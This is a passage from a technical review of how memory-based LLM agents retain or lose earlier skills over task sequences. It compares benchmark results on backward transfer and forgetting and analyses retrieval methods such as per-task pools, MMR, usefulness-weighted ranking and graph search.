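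The results may also depend on the model. Chen and colleagues tried their documents with five models and found small gains for the three weakest, which fixed at most 31% of bugs unaided. The two strongest fixed fewer bugs with the documents, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Supplying the document for the bug labelled as related didn't reverse this, so poor retrieval wasn't the cause. They ran most of these conditions only once, but the pattern suggests that advice that helps a weaker model can distract one that would have fixed the bug alone.

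## What happens over longer task sequences

Hu and colleagues' experiment stops after two tasks, and most of its backward effects are too small to distinguish from chance. In a longer sequence, memory accumulates more entries, and researchers can re-test an old problem after different numbers of later tasks. But many of the agents in these longer studies also rewrite or delete entries, so a drop in performance on an old task doesn't always mean the agent failed to retrieve a memory that is still stored.

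### Gains that stop growing

Dong and colleagues ran SeqMem-Eval on six streams: 132 programming problems, 500 in mathematics, 873 in engineering, 1,170 in physics, 911 requests to write a software library call, and 140 household tasks from ALFWorld. The agent saw each problem once and updated its memory afterwards. Their re-test results are for Qwen3-8B.

Backward transfer was often positive over short distances, so agents tended to do better on a problem after storing it and a few others. Over longer distances it fluctuated or shrank, though it should have grown if later experience had kept adding useful lessons.

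Even right after an agent stored its attempt at a problem, its score on that same problem often rose by less than 5 points, and sometimes it fell. The record may have contained little that could help. A copy of a successful attempt can't raise the score, and a record of a failed one shows a wrong answer, which rules out only one option on a ten-option multiple-choice question.

Forgetting generally rose with distance, though chance alone would produce some rise in this measure. Dong and colleagues suggest that updates overwrite useful content, dilute it, or lead the retriever to less relevant entries. The curves alone can't separate these causes.

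### Recent, similar and structured memories

The methods in these streams fall into three types. ExpRecent shows the model the last 3 or 10 problems, regardless of topic. ExpRAG uses embeddings to find the three most similar past problems. The structured methods do more to process what they store. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) extracts routines, Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps rewriting a set of notes, and G-Memory links past tasks and insights in a graph.

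With a recent window of size k, a problem's own record leaves the prompt after k more problems. Dong and colleagues found that backward transfer could turn negative once this happened. This is a little odd, because the agent got its starting score before it had stored the record, so losing the record should only return the score to its starting level. The neighbouring problems probably explain the further drop. The engineering stream, for example, groups problems by subject, so an agent first met a heat-transfer question just after several others like it. By the re-test, the window might contain only electronics problems.

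ExpRAG was steadier, with backward transfer often near zero. But the re-test repeats the stored problem word for word, so that problem's record should rank at or near the top however large the pool grows. The result therefore doesn't show that similarity retrieval avoids loss of access.

G-Memory sometimes had stronger positive backward transfer, but the transfer rose and fell as distance increased. It also used about 13 times as many tokens as the agent without memory, compared with 4 to 5 times for ExpRecent and ExpRAG.

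Dong and colleagues traced one loss to its source by following a question about steam condensing in a pipe while ExpeL, which keeps at most 20 insights, worked through the engineering stream. The agent answered correctly at four of the first five checkpoints, when the list still held between one and six insights about heat. By the sixth checkpoint, insights from later subjects had replaced all of them, and the agent got the question wrong from then on. The retriever kept finding relevant worked examples, and their similarity to the question rose from 0.678 to 0.753. The agent had therefore lost content that a better retriever would not have recovered. This is a single question, though, and the one early failure came when the list held the most insights about heat.

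### What average accuracy hides

Most benchmarks report an agent's average accuracy over a stream. Dong and colleagues compared this with accuracy on held-out problems that the agent never practised. These are the results for library calls with Qwen3-8B:

| Method | During the stream | Held-out problems, final memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| ExpRecent, last 3 | 63.9% | 67.5% |
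| ExpRecent, last 10 | 64.3% | 54.2% |
| ExpRAG | 67.0% | 61.7% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| AWM | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| G-Memory | 80.8% | 67.5% |
| ExpeL, one attempt | 70.6% | 66.7% |
| ExpeL, up to three attempts | 82.0% | 73.3% |

G-Memory raised accuracy by 16.3 points during the stream but did not raise it on the held-out problems. With only 120 held-out problems, differences of a few points mean little, but a 16-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. Whatever the agent gained from neighbouring problems in the stream did not carry over to new problems through its final memory.

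Plotting accuracy over time can also overstate degradation. AWM finished the ALFWorld stream with 51.4% of problems solved, 48.6 points below its peak, which Dong and colleagues count as severe degradation. But that peak was 100%, and a cumulative score can be 100% only before the agent's first failure. Later problems may have been harder, and only the same curve for an agent without memory would show whether they were.

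*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced ExpRecent and ExpRAG and turned existing datasets into streams of this kind. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average score on its question-answering and tool-use sets was 0.54 without memory, 0.59 with ExpRAG and 0.48 with AWM. These averages measure how much earlier problems help with later ones, so an agent could score well and still lose what it had learned at the start.

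### Helpful and harmful histories

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, controlled what came between the tests. They used 120 Python programming tasks and 120 tasks that involve using tools over several turns. To find out which tasks help or harm performance on others, they showed three models one task as an example before another and recorded whether the score rose or fell. They labeled a pair helpful or harmful if at least two models agreed. The labels remained accurate when they combined programming examples. Sets of 3 to 12 helpful examples raised scores by 9 to 14 points, and harmful sets lowered them by 10 to 16.

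Each sequence tracked the agent's performance on one probe task. The agent attempted the probe with an empty memory, practised five helpful tasks as a warm-up, and attempted the probe again. It then worked through 100 more tasks, attempting the probe again after every 6 to 12 of them. In one condition 70% of those tasks were helpful, and in the other 70% were harmful. The agent never stored its attempts at the probe, so, unlike in SeqMem-Eval, it couldn't look up its own earlier answer. Each condition had 50 sequences with five runs each, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

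Their backward transfer (BWT) counts only rises above the score after the warm-up, and their forgetting (FGT) counts only falls below it, so neither can be negative. Subtracting forgetting from backward transfer gives the ordinary signed change. Their forward transfer (FWT) starts from the very first attempt, so the published averages also reveal how much each agent gained from its warm-up:

$$\text{warm-up gain} = \text{FWT} - (\text{BWT} - \text{FGT})$$

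The table applies this to the programming tasks. All figures are points above the first attempt, and "later" is the average over the remaining probes.

| Agent | What it stores | Mostly helpful: after warm-up | Later | Mostly harmful: after warm-up | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | Trajectories | +6.0 | +0.7 | +20.0 | +5.1 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Trajectories | −0.4 | +4.6 | +17.2 | +7.0 |
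| Clin | Causal rules | +5.6 | +3.2 | +16.8 | +7.0 |
| SimpleMem | Compressed guidance | −0.4 | +1.4 | +11.6 | +5.8 |
| MemRL | Records weighted by reward | +3.6 | +0.8 | +8.0 | +5.4 |
| AutoSkill | Skills | +6.8 | +6.7 | +7.2 | +6.7 |
| AWM | Workflows | −2.0 | −4.7 | −1.2 | −8.4 |
| SkillClaw | Skills | −0.4 | −1.9 | −1.2 | −4.7 |

Yang and colleagues stress that every agent's performance fell during the mostly harmful histories, and that agents without a selection step were the most vulnerable. BGE-M3 RAG, which retrieves the most similar trajectories, fell by about 15 points, while AutoSkill hardly changed. But BGE-M3 RAG had also gained the most from the warm-up. The share of that gain the agents kept ranged from 25% for BGE-M3 RAG to 93% for AutoSkill, yet all six agents that benefited from the warm-up ended 5 to 7 points above their first attempt, so their memories were about equally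 useful by the end.

The high starting points are consistent with the ranking mechanism. After the warm-up, the pool holds experience from only five tasks, all chosen to help, so almost anything the retriever returns is useful. A hundred tasks later, the retriever has to rank the helpful entries against many others. BGE-M3 RAG lost most of its gain even when 70% of the new tasks were helpful. Logging what the retriever returned at each probe would directly measure how much of the loss came from helpful entries being displaced.

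The two conditions aren't directly comparable, however. Both had a warm-up of five helpful tasks, but it raised BGE-M3 RAG's score by 6 points in one condition and by 20 in the mostly harmful one. Each condition had its own sample of sequences, and the probes in the mostly harmful one evidently benefited much more from helpful tasks. Their scores then had further to fall, which probably makes harmful histories look more damaging than they are.

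Scores changed much less on the tool-use tasks, where all the curves stayed within about 5 points of the score after the warm-up. For three agents, a mostly harmful history caused no visible extra loss. Here too, losses were not visible in the averages, since BGE-M3 RAG and MemRL both beat the agent without memory on average accuracy over the sequence even though their probe scores fell below the first attempt.

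The best form of memory also varied by task. AutoSkill had the highest average on programming in the mostly helpful condition, at 73.9% compared with 70.2% without memory, but it scored slightly below no memory on tool use. Clin showed the reverse pattern. Yang and colleagues conclude that concrete experience suits single-turn coding and abstract rules suit longer interactions. However, they tested only one dataset of each kind, so many other differences between the datasets could explain the pattern.

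A filter between the retriever and the model, which could keep, summarise or drop the retrieved material, reduced forgetting in every setting tested. For AWM on programming with mostly harmful histories, the reduction was 13.1 points. But by the same calculation, the filter lowered AWM's warm-up gain by 12 points and improved its later scores by only 1.7, so nearly all of the reduction in forgetting came from a lower starting point. With mostly helpful histories, the filter raised AWM's later scores by 8.4 points.

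### The order of tasks

The order of tasks can change which agent looks best. In a small preliminary test, Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders, with three runs of each. Clin had the highest average accuracy in one order and the lowest in the other. Rankings can flip when scores are close, so this result is a good reason not to rely on a single order but weak evidence of how much order matters.

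A more controlled experiment used shorter sequences. Each agent attempted a programming probe three times, practising five tasks between one attempt and the next. Each block of five tasks was entirely helpful or entirely harmful, and every combination of blocks used the same probes. All eight agents improved after a helpful first block, but only four did after a harmful one. The other four got worse, including BGE-M3 RAG, which fell 14.7 points.

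Seven of the eight agents recovered some performance when a helpful block followed a harmful one, and five lost some when the order was reversed. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents respond more to recent experience than to their whole history.

The same pattern would appear without any preference for recent entries. Suppose the retriever ignores age and performance depends only on the mix of entries in the pool. Adding harmful entries after a helpful block then lowers the score, and adding helpful entries after a harmful block raises it. Both sequences end with five tasks of each kind in memory, so their final scores are the same. Showing a recency effect would require comparing the final scores under the two orders.

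Task order can still matter for an agent whose retriever ignores dates, because the memories it retrieves while practising affect the ones it writes. Order matters more directly when memory has a fixed size, as with ExpeL's 20 insights, because a long run of problems on one subject can push out everything about another.

### Stability and plasticity without a re-test

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Its six tasks are built around regularities that a model couldn't know in advance. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names, and a migration renames some of the tables halfway through. In another, it maps radio transmitters over 90 scans, and in a third it plays 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits. The other three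 involve sales forecasts, clinical studies and work on a codebase.

They measure learning as a margin over a reset agent, which here starts afresh on each problem, and divide it by the room for improvement:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{kept}} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. A gain of 25% means that experience supplied a quarter of what the system lacked.

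To split the gain, they use the points at which a task changes, such as the arrival of a new poker opponent. The stability part comes from the first problem after each change (including the first problem of the run), and the plasticity part comes from all the others:

$$\hat g_{\text{stab}} = f_B\,\frac{\bar r_B^{\text{kept}} - \bar r_B^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}} \qquad \hat g_{\text{plas}} = f_W\,\frac{\bar r_W^{\text{kept}} - \bar r_W^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}$$

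B is the set of first problems, W is the rest, and $f_B$ and $f_W$ are their shares of the total. The two parts add up to the whole gain. They are separated because an agent facing a change has only old experience to go on, whereas afterwards it also has feedback on the new situation.

This kind of stability is closer to forward transfer than to backward transfer, because it measures whether old experience helps with something new. Poker comes closest to re-testing an old ability. The first opponent, who calls every bet, leaves after hand 20 and returns for hands 51 to 60. An agent that remembered this opponent could profit on all ten of those hands, but only hand 51 counts towards stability. The other nine count as plasticity, even if the agent is using what it learned 40 hands earlier.

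By this measure, the most stable system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad that it rewrote as it went. Systems that kept the full history in the prompt were the most plastic, along with Claude Code, a coding agent that compresses long conversations. GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, either with its full history or with ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons. The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret. In one example from the radio task, Asawa and colleagues give stability values of 13.5% and 9%, but with three stages in 90 scans the formula can't produce more than about 4%. They probably left out the weighting by $f_B$ in that example.

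The overall gains are clearer, and they show how much the form of memory matters when the model stays the same:

| Model | Memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% |
| | Claude Code | 23.9% |
| | Notepad | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% |
| | Full history | 20.1% |
| | Codex | 14.6% |
| | ACE | 8.6% |
| | Notepad | 7.8% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in the prompt works better than using dedicated memory systems. But on this measure, Mem0, which they set to retrieve ten facts at a time, matched the full history's gain at the same cost.

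Mem0 gained more than the full history on the database task (0.32 per question against 0.21, where 1 is a perfect score) but less on the radio task (0.16 per scan against 0.29). One plausible reason is that a database question may need only one or two stored facts, such as the format of a price column, while a complete map of the transmitters has to combine many old observations, and a retriever that returns ten can easily miss some.

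Accumulated experience sometimes hurt performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) over 120 poker hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept its notes from hand to hand. The same model with its full history won 340, slightly more than it did without any history.

The failure examples suggest that an agent can have the right experience available and still misuse it. In the sales task, one agent decided from a single score that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame and submitted a flat forecast of about 230 a year. After the next score, it switched to a forecast that grew from 321 to 580. In the clinical task, another agent gave the same survival estimate for 28 of 36 groups because the current study didn't measure the relevant variables, although earlier studies had. Asawa and colleagues classify this as a failure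 of plasticity, but it looks at least as much like a failure to use old knowledge, so even their own examples don't clearly separate plasticity from stability.

### Losses on earlier domains

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, held the model fixed and directly measured how learning a new domain affected accuracy on old ones. Their agent built a Dynamic Cheatsheet on three kinds of mathematics (counting and probability, prealgebra, and number theory), then moved on to geometry, with 30 practice problems in each domain. They tested it on 200 new problems from each old domain before and after the geometry phase. Averaged over the three domains and two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.6%.

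Because the weights never changed, any real drop must come from the stored experience or how the agent used it. But the drop is small, and the experiment used only one random seed. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points if the 1,200 answers are treated as independent. The experiment also compared only different states of the memory, so it's unclear how much of the 83.9% came from memory. And since the agent could revise and delete notes, the result doesn't separate failures to retrieve notes from the loss of their content.

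Another of their experiments shows how an agent can permanently lose skills it has stopped retrieving. The agent kept at most 30 skills, retrieved the five most relevant, and deleted the least frequently used when it ran out of space. As it moved from algebra to geometry and then number theory, new skills took up more of the retrievals, so the older ones looked unused and the agent deleted them. It could not recover them even with a better retriever, whereas an agent that only appends entries could.

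Some collapses in performance have nothing to do with memory. *SEAGym* (2026) takes an agent that modifies its own software, saves snapshots of it, and runs each snapshot on the same 80 training tasks. One snapshot solved only 6 tasks because an update had broken the format of the messages sent to the model, causing errors in 66 runs. After a repair, the final version solved 38 tasks that the broken snapshot had failed, and failed only one that the broken snapshot had solved. Without the error log, the drop would have looked like catastrophic forgetting.

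### Comparing the studies

These studies re-test different things and start from different scores, so their numbers can't go on one scale.

| Study | What the agent faces again | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | New problems from the old task | Just after practising that task |
| Dong and colleagues | The identical problem, already stored | Before storing it |
| Yang and colleagues | The identical problem, never stored | After a five-task warm-up |
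| Yu and colleagues | New problems from old domains | Before the new domain |
| Asawa and colleagues | Only the returning poker opponents | The same system starting afresh |

For example, a problem's own record can raise the score in Dong and colleagues' version of backward transfer, which isn't possible in Yang and colleagues' version. Even so, across the re-tests, gains from stored experience often shrink as more accumulates, by amounts that vary greatly between methods. The Mem0 experiment in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, where a small early benefit was followed by harm, fits this pattern. These results don't show how much of the shrinkage is loss of access, because in each case the agents changed their entries, the researchers didn't isolate retrieval, or both.

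It is also unclear whether stronger models avoid the problem. In Asawa and colleagues' tests with the full history in the prompt, the larger model learned less from experience in both model families where they tested two models. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% and Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% and Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. The difference between the Gemini models is well outside the margins of error. However, these figures measure learning, and a model that learns less from its history may also have less to forget.

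There is little evidence on whether the newest models retain old abilities, partly because much of the recent work measures forward transfer, the effect of earlier tasks on later ones. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent practises two basic tasks and then attempts a harder one that builds on them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) requires agents to pass each level to unlock the next, and identifies continual learning as a key challenge for current agent software. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) follows agents through a series of machine-learning research projects and measures how earlier projects affect where the agents start, what they explore and what they achieve in later ones. It also describes AgentCL, a benchmark with controlled task streams in coding, deep research and language reasoning, which tests whether agents can combine what they learned on separate tasks.

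## Separating tasks and changing what is retrieved

When new entries outrank an old one that is still in the pool, an agent can regain access to the old entry by keeping the new ones out of the search or by changing how the retriever chooses among entries. Either change is easy to undo because the stored text stays the same.

### A separate pool for each task

The simplest way to separate tasks is to give each one its own pool of memory entries. When the agent returns to plain placing, the retriever searches only plain-placing entries, so 200 clean-and-place entries can't displace any of them. If the agent hasn't added to that pool since, the same query returns the same entries as before, and later tasks can neither hurt nor help performance on plain placing.

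Hu and colleagues' results show how giving each task a separate memory pool would affect scores, because an agent with separate pools would score the same as one that had practised only one task. With trajectories, agents that had practised the other task first scored an average of 2.6 points lower than single-task agents over the four tasks, so separate pools would have been slightly better. With bundled insights, they scored 5.1 points higher, a gain that separate pools would have prevented.

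*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme form of separation. Its agent makes ten passes over a set of problems, and in one version it could learn only from its own earlier attempts at the same problem. This restriction lowered the share of problems it solved at least once from 80.4% to 71.4% on operating-system tasks and from 98.1% to 93.0% on ALFWorld. It made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam (60.6% and 61.0%), a set of very hard questions with little in common, so separation does little harm when experience on one task is of little use on others.

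The agent also has to know which task it is facing. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a router to identify the task. They mixed the 301 problems from Asawa and colleagues' benchmark with 97 banking conversations and removed the task labels. Before the agent attempts each problem, this router reads the problem and a short description of each existing cluster of experience, then picks a cluster or starts a new one. The agent reads from and writes to that cluster only.

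The table gives the average reward over five runs, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

| Model | No memory | One shared history | Histories split by router | Router also picks the type of memory | True task known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 | 0.284 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 | 0.478 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 | 0.312 |
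| Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 | 0.408 |

One shared history was hardly better than no memory, but splitting the same kind of history into clusters helped every model a great deal. Guessing the task reduced performance only slightly with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 (last two columns), and by about 0.07 with the other two models. The full system also cost 65–72% less to run than the shared history.

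This is good evidence that mixing unrelated experience hurts current models too. It is weaker evidence about loss of access, because the shared history was a long prompt that dropped its oldest messages when full, with no top-k search. Philip and colleagues also compared the systems on reward and cost over the stream, rather than by re-testing old tasks. A router can also create clusters so broad that they mix unrelated experience, or so narrow that they block transfer. A cluster's description never changes after its creation, so a poor one keeps misdirecting later problems.

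When tasks are very different, ordinary similarity search may separate them well enough. Zhang and colleagues trained one pool on operating-system tasks and another on database tasks, merged them, and tested the agent again without further training. Success went from 78.8% to 78.4% on the operating-system tasks and stayed at 96.0% on the database tasks. This comes close to a direct test of backward transfer through retrieval, since only the competing entries changed. But the test was easy because shell commands and database queries share little vocabulary, and the agent had already practised the test problems, so its own record of each one was probably in the pool. *MemCollab* separates tasks more explicitly by making retrieval depend on the task's category.

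### How LifeMem divides its memory

*LifeMem* separates trajectories by environment but shares general lessons across environments. It learns from recorded trajectories, which it processes as follows:

1. A language model sorts the first five trajectories into clusters by workflow (the sequence of steps, whatever the subject) and describes each cluster.
2. For each new trajectory, the system finds the four most similar stored ones and looks up their clusters. A language model adds the trajectory to one of these or starts a new cluster.
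3. If a cluster becomes too large and too varied, a language model splits it.
4. For each cluster, a language model writes three to five general rules, called a skill.

The splitting rule uses the embeddings of the cluster's n trajectories, scaled to vectors $x_i$ of length 1. It measures how closely they point in the same direction:

$$R = \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \right\|$$

R is 1 if all the vectors are identical and falls as they spread out. A cluster splits when n > 50 and R < 0.95. Since R² is the average cosine over all pairs of trajectories (including each trajectory paired with itself), R < 0.95 means the average cosine is below about 0.90.

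For a new task, the retriever returns the most similar trajectories from the same environment only. The agent also gets the skills of the clusters that contain those trajectories. A cluster can hold trajectories from several environments, so a skill can carry a lesson from one environment to another.

The size limit seems to matter more than the variety condition. On ALFWorld, splitting on size alone scored 57.5%, compared with 58.2% for the full rule, a difference of one test problem. Changing the limit from 50 trajectories to 10, 30 or 80 lowered the score to 48.5%, 53.0% and 51.5% respectively. The main comparison also reports 58.2% for ALFWorld, so it used the settings that did best on the test problems, which probably inflates the system's score a little.

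### The ten-environment comparison

The main comparison uses the same ten environments as the Synapse example in "Measuring backward transfer in a shared memory pool". This table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The relative figures are published, and I calculated the others from the scores on the eight tasks that have a backward transfer value.

| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Change in points | Relative backward transfer |
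|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 46.7% | 43.6% | −3.1 | −7.04% |
| ExpeL | 46.0% | 46.6% | +0.7 | +3.10% |
| AutoSkill | 38.9% | 36.9% | −2.0 | −8.54% |
| LifeMem | 46.9% | 49.2% | +2.3 | +5.66% |

LifeMem and Synapse performed almost equally well just after learning each task. The whole difference between them arose later, as other tasks filled the memory, so LifeMem's advantage here is stability, with no visible loss of plasticity. Its relative backward transfer was also positive with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (+3.11%) and Qwen3-32B (+6.68%), while that of all three other methods was negative with both models.

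*LifeMem* tested whether better retrieval would let Synapse match its own method, which averaged 44.13% over all nine test sets. A stronger embedding model raised Synapse's average from 39.18% to 40.55%. Adding a reranker instead (a second model that rescores a longer list of candidates) lowered it to 37.29%. The paper concludes that refining retrieval isn't enough and that agents need its hierarchy of skills. But neither change stopped Synapse from retrieving trajectories from the wrong environment, and LifeMem's own filter also changes retrieval.

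### How much the environment filter explains

LifeMem without skills is just a similarity search restricted to the current environment, because the clusters affect only the skills. This version scored 42.84%, so it kept about three quarters of the full system's lead over Synapse. With the other two models, it kept a little over 40% of the lead. The version with skills but no trajectories scored 37.61%, below Synapse.

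The ablation does not report backward transfer, but the filter's effect can be partly inferred from the design. No ALFWorld trajectories are added after the agent moves on to other tasks, so with the filter, an ALFWorld query returns the same trajectories at the end of the sequence as it did just after learning. The filter alone should therefore give a backward transfer of about zero, which would account for 3.1 of the 5.4 points between Synapse and LifeMem. The remaining 2.3 must come from skills that improved as other tasks added to their clusters, or from chance. The largest rise was on ALFWorld, at ten problems out of 134.

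These estimates are rough because Synapse differs from LifeMem in other ways, such as how it summarises the current state. A simple way to check them would be to give Synapse the same filter and re-test it on old tasks.

The test of task order also favours the filter over the skills:

| Method (GPT-4o-mini) | Related tasks together | All problems shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 39.18% | 39.18% |
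| ExpeL | 41.85% | 39.37% |
| AutoSkill | 33.22% | 32.13% |
| LifeMem | 44.13% | 39.63% |

LifeMem's lead almost disappears when the problems are shuffled. Yet the stored trajectories are the same in either order, so the version without skills should still score about 42.84%. If so, skills written during a shuffled stream made the agent about 3 points worse than having none. Holding back trajectories until five from the same task had arrived raised the full system to 41.64%, still short of that mark. With DeepSeek, LifeMem kept a clearer lead when shuffled, with 44.34% against 41.88% for the next best method. (Synapse's shuffled score with that model, 41.14%, is identical to the score without memory, which may be a copying error.)

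Skills were more useful on tasks the agent had never practised. One test gave airline customer service problems to an agent with experience only in retail. GPT-4o-mini solved 32% of them without memory, 26% with Synapse, and 38% with LifeMem's skills, whether or not it also saw trajectories. On FEVER, which asks whether claims are true, it scored 40% without memory, 38% with Synapse, 47% with skills alone and 49% with both skills and trajectories. The tests had only 50 and 100 problems respectively, so the airline gain is three problems. The direction of these results still agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that insights transfer better than trajectories, and it supports sharing insights across tasks while keeping trajectories separate.

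In all these tests, the system knew which environment it was in, and the environments had very different commands. Plain placing and clean-and-place tasks both belong to ALFWorld, so filtering by environment would not have kept the record of the unwashed bowl out of the prompt.

### Choosing entries that differ

A retriever can also make room for an old entry by refusing to spend several places on copies of the same advice. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998, picks entries one at a time. *DOVA* (2026), a system of research agents, uses it for memory in this form:

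$$\text{MMR}(e) = \lambda\, s(q,e) - (1-\lambda)\max_{e' \in S} s(e,e')$$

Here s is similarity, q is the query and S is the set of entries already chosen. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalises similarity to the closest entry in S. DOVA sets λ to 0.5 by default.

Suppose an agent with k = 2 has to put a clean bowl in the fridge, and its pool holds these entries (the numbers are invented):

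| Entry | Similarity to query | Similarity to A | MMR score after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wash the object at the sink first | 0.90 | – | – |
| B: clean the object at the sink before placing it | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 |
| C: open the fridge before putting anything in | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.150 |

Plain ranking returns A and B, which contain the same advice, while MMR selects A and then C. If λ were above about 0.75, MMR would select B instead of C. The penalty can also cause MMR to select an irrelevant entry. For example, an entry about desk lamps with a similarity of 0.32 to the query and 0 to A would score 0.16 and beat C.

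MMR could help a lot when an agent has just written 200 similar entries, because once it selects one of them, it penalizes the rest. But systems usually apply MMR only to a shortlist of the entries most similar to the query. If the new entries fill all 50 places on the shortlist, the old entry is never scored. The same limit applies to *MemHarness* (2026), which fetches a larger set of candidates, removes near-duplicates and keeps the top three. MMR also doesn't prevent the retrieval diversity collapse that Hu and colleagues found, because it varies the entries within one result, but near-identical queries will still get near-identical results.

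*Recall What Is Missing* (Feng and Fan, 2026) compares MMR with Feng and Fan's method, MemPursuit, on LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations. MemPursuit approximates the query's vector by a weighted average of the vectors it has chosen so far. It subtracts this average from the query's vector, then picks the entry that best matches the remainder.

One question from another benchmark asked how much older the user's grandmother was than the user. Plain ranking returned the grandmother's age and repeated descriptions of her 75th birthday. It ranked the user's own age 11th, outside the ten memories it returned, while MemPursuit picked it sixth.

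| Entries read | Plain ranking | MMR | MemPursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.8% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 79.6% | 83.3% | 85.1% |
| 50 | below 85.1% | 86.1% | 87.1% |

Diversity therefore helps with questions that need several facts. However, these accuracy figures are for a fixed store, and Feng and Fan did not retest after adding experience of another task. The gains also may not carry over to trajectories. The reranker BGE-v2-m3, which scores relevance and ignores diversity, did even better on LoCoMo, with 87.1% from 20 entries, but when *LifeMem* used what appears to be the same reranker on Synapse's trajectories, the agent did worse.

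MemPursuit needed about 9 milliseconds per question and the reranker about 274. Using a full language model to judge relevance takes far more computation. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) points out that T queries with N candidates each can require T × N judgements, or 200,000 for 1,000 queries with 200 candidates each. It proposes to have the model judge a few candidates per query and estimate the rest from past judgements.

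### Ranking by past usefulness

Similarity can't tell a good record from a bad one about the same kind of task. MemRL therefore stores a third item with each key and content, a number Q that estimates how useful the entry has been. Zhang and colleagues retrieve in two steps. The retriever first takes the most similar entries (5 or 10, depending on the benchmark), ignoring any below a similarity threshold. It then ranks these by

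$$(1-\lambda)\,\hat{s} + \lambda\,\hat{Q}$$

where the hats mean that similarity and usefulness are rescaled to a common scale, and returns the best 3 or 5. After the attempt, every entry that was in the prompt gets an update:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

The reward r is 1 for success and −1 for failure, α is 0.3, and Q starts at 0. Three successes in a row raise Q to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66. One failure then lowers it to 0.16.

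Equal weights for similarity and usefulness (λ = 0.5) worked best. With the pool frozen after training, MemRL averaged 79.4% on new problems, compared with 76.5% for plain similarity search and 70.9% without memory.

Zhang and colleagues report a forgetting rate, the share of current failures that the agent had previously solved. On Humanity's Last Exam, it averaged 4.1% for MemRL and 5.1% for MemP, a system that stores procedures and has no learned Q. The measure re-tests old problems, but the agent practises the same 2,500 questions on every pass, so the rate doesn't show what happens after a switch to another task. Chance also contributes to the rate, because the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

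The MemRL paper also argues mathematically that its method prevents catastrophic forgetting. The proof assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed, but the mix changes in a task sequence. Each memory entry has a single learned usefulness score, Q, shared across all the tasks it is retrieved for. Suppose an entry for plain placing has reached a Q of 0.66, and the agent then retrieves it for two clean-and-place tasks and fails both. Its Q falls to 0.16 and then to about −0.19. When plain placing returns, the entry ranks lower than before, although it is still just as good for that task. Ranking by learned usefulness can therefore itself cause the agent to lose access to useful entries.

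*RoMeRL* (2026) notes two further difficulties with such methods. Only retrieved entries get updates, so an entry that has dropped out of the results can't gain value even if it is useful, and every new entry adds another value to learn. New entries also start at 0, below any old entry with a good record, which protects old experience but can slow the uptake of new experience. Sharing one reward among all the entries in the prompt slows learning further because useless entries get credit for successes they didn't contribute to.

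The best evidence on backward transfer comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested MemRL on sequences of programming tasks. MemRL lost fewer points after the warm-up than plain similarity search, but it had also gained fewer to begin with, and the two finished within half a point of each other.

### Following links between entries

Graph-based retrieval can reach an entry that doesn't resemble the query. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) presents HippoRAG 2, which uses Personalized PageRank to rank items in a network by how often a random walk along the links would visit them. The walk starts at items that match the query and regularly jumps back to them. A query about a bowl could lead to an entry about opening the fridge through other entries that mention both the bowl and the fridge.

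*From RAG to Memory* reports improvements over standard retrieval in recalling facts, making sense of long material and connecting related items. Those results concern the quality of recall, but Yang and colleagues' study offers some evidence on backward transfer. In that study, HippoRAG 2 lost more than half of its warm-up gain during a mostly harmful history, but during a mostly helpful one it was the only one of the eight agents to improve by more than two points. One plausible reason is that helpful new entries add useful links, although a single set of sequences can't establish that.

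Linked entries still compete for retrieval. If a word connects to two entries, a walker on the network splits its visits from that word between them, and after 200 more entries use the word, it splits them among 202. Someone also has to build the network and keep it up to date, and Feng and Fan cite work that found this upkeep to be a substantial burden as memory grows.

### Retrieving nothing

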